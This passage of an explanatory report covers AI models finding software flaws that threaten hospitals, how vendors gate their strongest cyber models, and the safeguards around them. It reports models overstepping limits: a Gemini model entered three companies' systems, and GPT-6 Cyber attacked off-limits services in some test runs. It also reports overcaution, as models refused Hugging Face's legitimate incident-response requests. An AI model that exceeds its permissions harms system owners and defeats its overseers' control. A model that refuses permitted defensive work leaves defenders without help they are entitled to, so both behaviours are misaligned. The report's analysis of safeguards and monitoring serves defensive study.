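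Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Eau Claire, told Wisconsin Public Radio that this concentration has both a benefit and a risk. A large company can afford the best models, but an attacker who finds a way into the shared platform could "bring everything down". That probably overstates the risk, except where one vendor hosts many hospitals' data.

The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose the blood-test program at Northfield has 100 flaws and the vendor fixes 90 of them. If an attacker has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the other ten, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one and will probably get in.

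The result changes if both sides use similar models, because the ten remaining flaws are then the ones that such models tend to miss. If the attacker has a 2% chance of finding each flaw, it finds at least one only 18% of the time. So the vendor is much safer if it searches first, with a model at least as good as the attacker's. The vendor also has to repeat the search. If each new model finds problems the previous one missed, as Martin says, a flaw that was hard to find in 2026 may be easy to find in 2027.

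Defenders found the flaws in Epic and OpenEMR, apparently before attackers did. Attackers got to MONAI Label first, but they had no special advantage. The program's code is public, and agents can find the flaw in minutes, so defenders would probably have found it too if they had looked. Nobody seems to have looked, or at least nobody had published a fix or a warning, and the project's last release was two years old. Defenders may therefore have a large advantage with Epic but almost none with a small research tool that nobody is paid to maintain.

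The failed attacks are also mildly encouraging. Agents that worked nonstop for 16 hours could not get into an ordinary university database, so even persistent attackers need a vulnerability to exploit.

These four cases are a poor sample, however, because attackers don't announce the flaws they find, as companies do. Amazon knew about the MONAI Label campaign only because someone had left a server open, so there could be many more like it. In May, H-ISAC, the health sector's information-sharing body, and the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics published a white paper on the risks of Mythos. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic’s Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, the paper warns that the model can find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Hospitals run those too, so attackers could still get in even if a records vendor found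 every flaw in its own code.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Finding a flaw before attackers do helps patients only if someone repairs it. In April, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, according to Fortune (2026). That figure covers all kinds of software and dates from about a week after Anthropic announced the model, when many vendors had had little time to respond, so it probably overstates the lasting backlog. But the worry that flaws will go unrepaired is widespread. Tal Kollender, founder of the security company Remedio, described tools like Mythos to Fortune as an "incredibly expensive alarm". *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes another industry veteran's argument that the real problem is fixing flaws.

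In November, a second wave of flaws in OpenEMR brought more than 100 new CVE entries. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counts just over 200 from the past decade, so roughly half may have arrived in that one month. Patches existed for the flaws, but attackers began using some of them within 24 hours of disclosure, trying to steal database passwords and gain lasting access.

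VulnCheck saw these attacks on honeypots, decoy systems it sets up to attract attackers. This shows that attackers were trying to break in, but not how many real clinics they got into. It is also unclear what part AI played. Starks does not say who or what found the November flaws, and no source says they are among the 38 from AISLE. VulnCheck's Jacob Baines describes the attackers' tools as "purpose-built (or AI-built)".

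Many organisations use CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities to decide what to patch first. On 30 November the list included MONAI Label, for which no fix had been available a week earlier, but none of the OpenEMR flaws, although an OpenEMR update was already available.

Attackers were almost as quick to exploit Java4Shell, but patching takes longer. Six days after the patch for PHP2Shell came out, about a third of the vulnerable machines in Wiz's count were still unpatched. Hospitals are probably slower than the average website owner because they often can't shut a system down for an update. There appear to be no 2026 figures on how long hospitals as a group take to install a patch.

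Until hospitals can patch within a day or so, defenders probably gain more from a flaw before it is public, and attackers gain more afterwards. AI may therefore help hospitals most by catching flaws before software is released, so that hospitals never have to patch them. OpenEMR's maintainers now run AISLE's analyser on new code before releasing it, and Miller says it is catching vulnerabilities. Clinics still have to replace the old version they are running today, however.

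## Who may use a model that can find such flaws?

To catch flaws before release, a software vendor needs a capable model that will look for them. Anyone can now use Gemini 4 Argon, but the public version has guardrails (training and filters that make it refuse or block harmful requests). Google gives a version without the cyber guardrails only to its own teams and to vetted organisations in its Fairwind Program. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest security models in similar ways.

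All three companies face the problem of dual use, which is that the same ability helps both defenders and attackers. If the vendor of Northfield's blood-test program asks a model to look for a way past the login page, the request may be identical to an attacker's. A company that wants to help only the vendor has to find out who is asking.

### Google's two versions of Argon

Google launched Fairwind on 2 September 2026 with the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and members got Argon on 30 September. Zorz reports that paying users of Google's programming interface and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan were to get it next. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced that Argon was available to everyone. Vetted defenders therefore had exclusive access for only 13 days, and their version without guardrails is probably a more lasting advantage than that head start.

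Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of the defenders it is meant for. The conditions are fairly strict:

- Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct.
- Members may simulate attacks with permission, take software apart to see how it works and analyse malicious programs, but only for defence or academic research.
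- Only internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams may use the cyber models. Each person logs in individually, with a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture.
- The organisation must track which employees have access and how they use it, and it may not share or resell that access.

These rules suit a large hospital chain with a security department. If Northfield has two IT staff who also handle general IT support, it has no security team to give access to. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so a hospital that isn't a Google Cloud customer would apparently have to become one first.

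Northfield's vendor is a better candidate. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), by Google's vice president for security and privacy, lists healthcare among the programme's priorities, along with technology platforms whose repairs protect millions of other users. A hospital software vendor could arguably qualify on either ground.

Flynn said at the launch that there were more than 650 members, and Riley repeated the figure four weeks later. Riley names two members, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, but no hospital or health-software vendor. Some hospitals or vendors may well have joined without publicity, given Google's priorities. Fewer organisations may have the strongest tools, because Google DeepMind writes that only "a set of" partners get its cyber models.

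### What protects the public version

Google trains Argon to refuse some requests and runs further checks while it answers. Zorz reports that separate monitors watch the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. After the launch, Google looks for misuse and acts against the accounts responsible.

In its safety report, Google evaluates the cyber safeguards for coverage (how much harmful activity they catch) and for robustness against people who try to get around them. Zorz adds that red teams from inside and outside the company attacked the safeguards to find weaknesses. Neither Zorz nor Riley gives a figure for how often harmful requests get through or how often the safeguards block legitimate ones. A useful assessment needs both figures, because a model that refused every security question would let no harmful requests through but couldn't help Northfield's vendor.

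OpenAI has published figures that show how much each layer can matter. For OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), its researchers measured how often models carried out advanced, high-risk security requests:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters removed for approved defenders | 2.0% |
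| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference for these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse them. "Without cyber guardrails" could therefore describe very different products, depending on whether Google removed Argon's filters, its trained refusals or both.

### Access to Astra and Mythos

OpenAI based its rules for GPT-6 Astra on the model's cyber rating. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the company's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to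 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later but kept its full cyber abilities for a small group. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the companies. It planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to attest that their work is lawful. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

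The newest model in the Red tier is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra. OpenAI released it on 5 November to selected customers, whose requests must normally come from approved networks (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). It found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity, and it too has a Critical rating. Yet neither it nor Astra got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, so good defences evidently still work against these models, at least in tests.

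Anthropic was more restrictive at first, offering Mythos only through Project Glasswing, which Epic joined. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that a general release would need strong, precise safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Anthropic nevertheless released a model of the same class to the public soon afterwards.

Since then, Anthropic has favored strong public safeguards over precise ones. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes filters on the public models that block most cyber work, including some legitimate programming. Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks, all of which include Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists the tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Glasswing members move to Specialized.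 In return for fewer filters, users accept closer monitoring (LeMagIT, *Cybersécurité et IA*, 2026).

| Company | What the public can use | What vetted defenders can use | Size of the vetted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Argon with guardrails | Argon without cyber guardrails | More than 650 organisations in September |
| OpenAI | Astra with safeguards | Astra with fewer limits, or GPT-6 Cyber | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September, across all Daybreak models |
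| Anthropic | Models that block most cyber work | Mythos 5.1 and others with fewer blocks | About 200 organisations in Glasswing in June |

The counts are hard to compare because the companies give access to different models on different terms. Anthropic's programme has the clearest public result for hospitals so far, since Epic has confirmed that it used its access to search its own code.

### The US government's part

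Google says it is taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, in which companies let officials examine a model before the public can use it. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. Outside tests are valuable because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to judge it leniently. But companies can decline to take part in the government's process. The coverage of Argon also doesn't mention what officials tested, what they found or whether Google changed anything as a result.

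The government has also restricted models after their release, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Amazon's chief executive and worries about Chinese access to Mythos had alarmed the administration. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter signed by nearly 150 security leaders. By October Anthropic was offering newer versions of both models.

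### Is the head start long enough?

Flynn argues for restricted access, saying it gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers have the same abilities. OpenAI makes the same argument. Epic's repairs support it, as do the fixes Mozilla has already released for many of the Firefox flaws.

Anthropic's Glasswing helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Repairing flaws is still slower than finding them, and two days after that report, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

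Suppose Northfield's vendor got Argon on 30 September, found a serious flaw in 10 days, spent 45 days writing and testing a patch, and then waited 20 days for hospitals to install it. The hospitals would be safe on 14 December, two months after the public release. Flynn says Google's CodeMender can produce a patch in minutes, which could shorten the writing but not the testing.

A 13-day head start is too short for that. The head start will last longer than 13 days only if the public version's guardrails hold and attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. Without published figures on how well the guardrails work, it is hard to judge how long it will last.

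### Small hospitals and a few large companies

Many defenders complain that restrictions hurt them more than they hurt attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models have often refused defenders' requests. The clearest case followed a July test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini writes that Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help responding, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model. A hospital could face the same refusals during an attack, when it would have much less time to find an alternative.

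SANS, a security training organisation, concluded from the June restrictions that a government can switch off a defender's best model overnight. It also cites the security researcher Katie Moussouris, who argued that the behaviour behind the government's order was the ordinary work of finding, fixing and testing flaws. OpenAI partly agrees with the critics. Its *Daybreak securing the world* states that such defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few".

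The companies can answer that small organisations don't have to buy or run these models themselves. Wiz scans some hospitals for free. Flynn reports that Google has put $36 million into 35 university-style "cyber clinics", which have helped more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and utilities for free. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to access, training and support for defenders with little money.

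That last sum is less help to hospitals than it sounds. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that it consists of credits, access and training rather than cash. OpenAI wants organisations to use it within six months, and hospitals are not on its list of priorities. They may benefit later through a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information among public organisations, including public hospitals.

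These offers address the cost of access but not the dependence, because the help comes from the same few companies, which can end it. Advice that isn't tied to one supplier would reduce the problem a little. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* that CHAI, a health AI coalition, set up a group in August to write guides on defending against frontier models and using them.

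### When vetting fails

OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk, "whether from misuse or misalignment". An approved employee could misuse the model, a thief could take over an approved account, or the model could test more than its user had permission to.

A large programme is very likely to have some accounts stolen, and background checks on organisations do little to prevent this. Suppose each of Fairwind's 650 members gave access to ten people, and each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. Google should then expect six or seven stolen accounts a year, and the chance of having none would be well under 1%.

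Vetting is only the first of several controls. Strong logins make accounts harder to steal, restricting access to approved networks makes a stolen password less useful, and records of staff use help a company notice misuse and cut it off. An attacker using a stolen Fairwind account would be monitored, unlike one running a model at home.

Training can also reduce the risk that a model exceeds its permission, as a Gemini model did when it entered three real companies' systems. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on a hard task surrounded by services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that it attacked them in about one in 1,400 runs (0.07%), compared with one in 18 (5.51%) for its predecessor. When OpenAI added safety instructions, it saw no violations. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the results don't show how Argon would behave.

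### Models that anyone can download

When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic warned that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, possibly to developers less committed to safety. Such abilities could also reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot watch how people use it or close an attacker's account. SANS notes that attackers had not waited for a frontier model, and the MONAI Label attackers ran their agents with an open-source framework.

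This argues strongly against relying on restrictions permanently, but less strongly against using them to gain time. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found, and Flynn says Google will work with the developers of open models on balancing openness and security. If a downloadable model matched Argon six months after Argon's launch, the vendor in the earlier example would have finished its repairs more than three months before then. The delay would not have helped a vendor that had no access to a strong model or whose customers never installed the patch.
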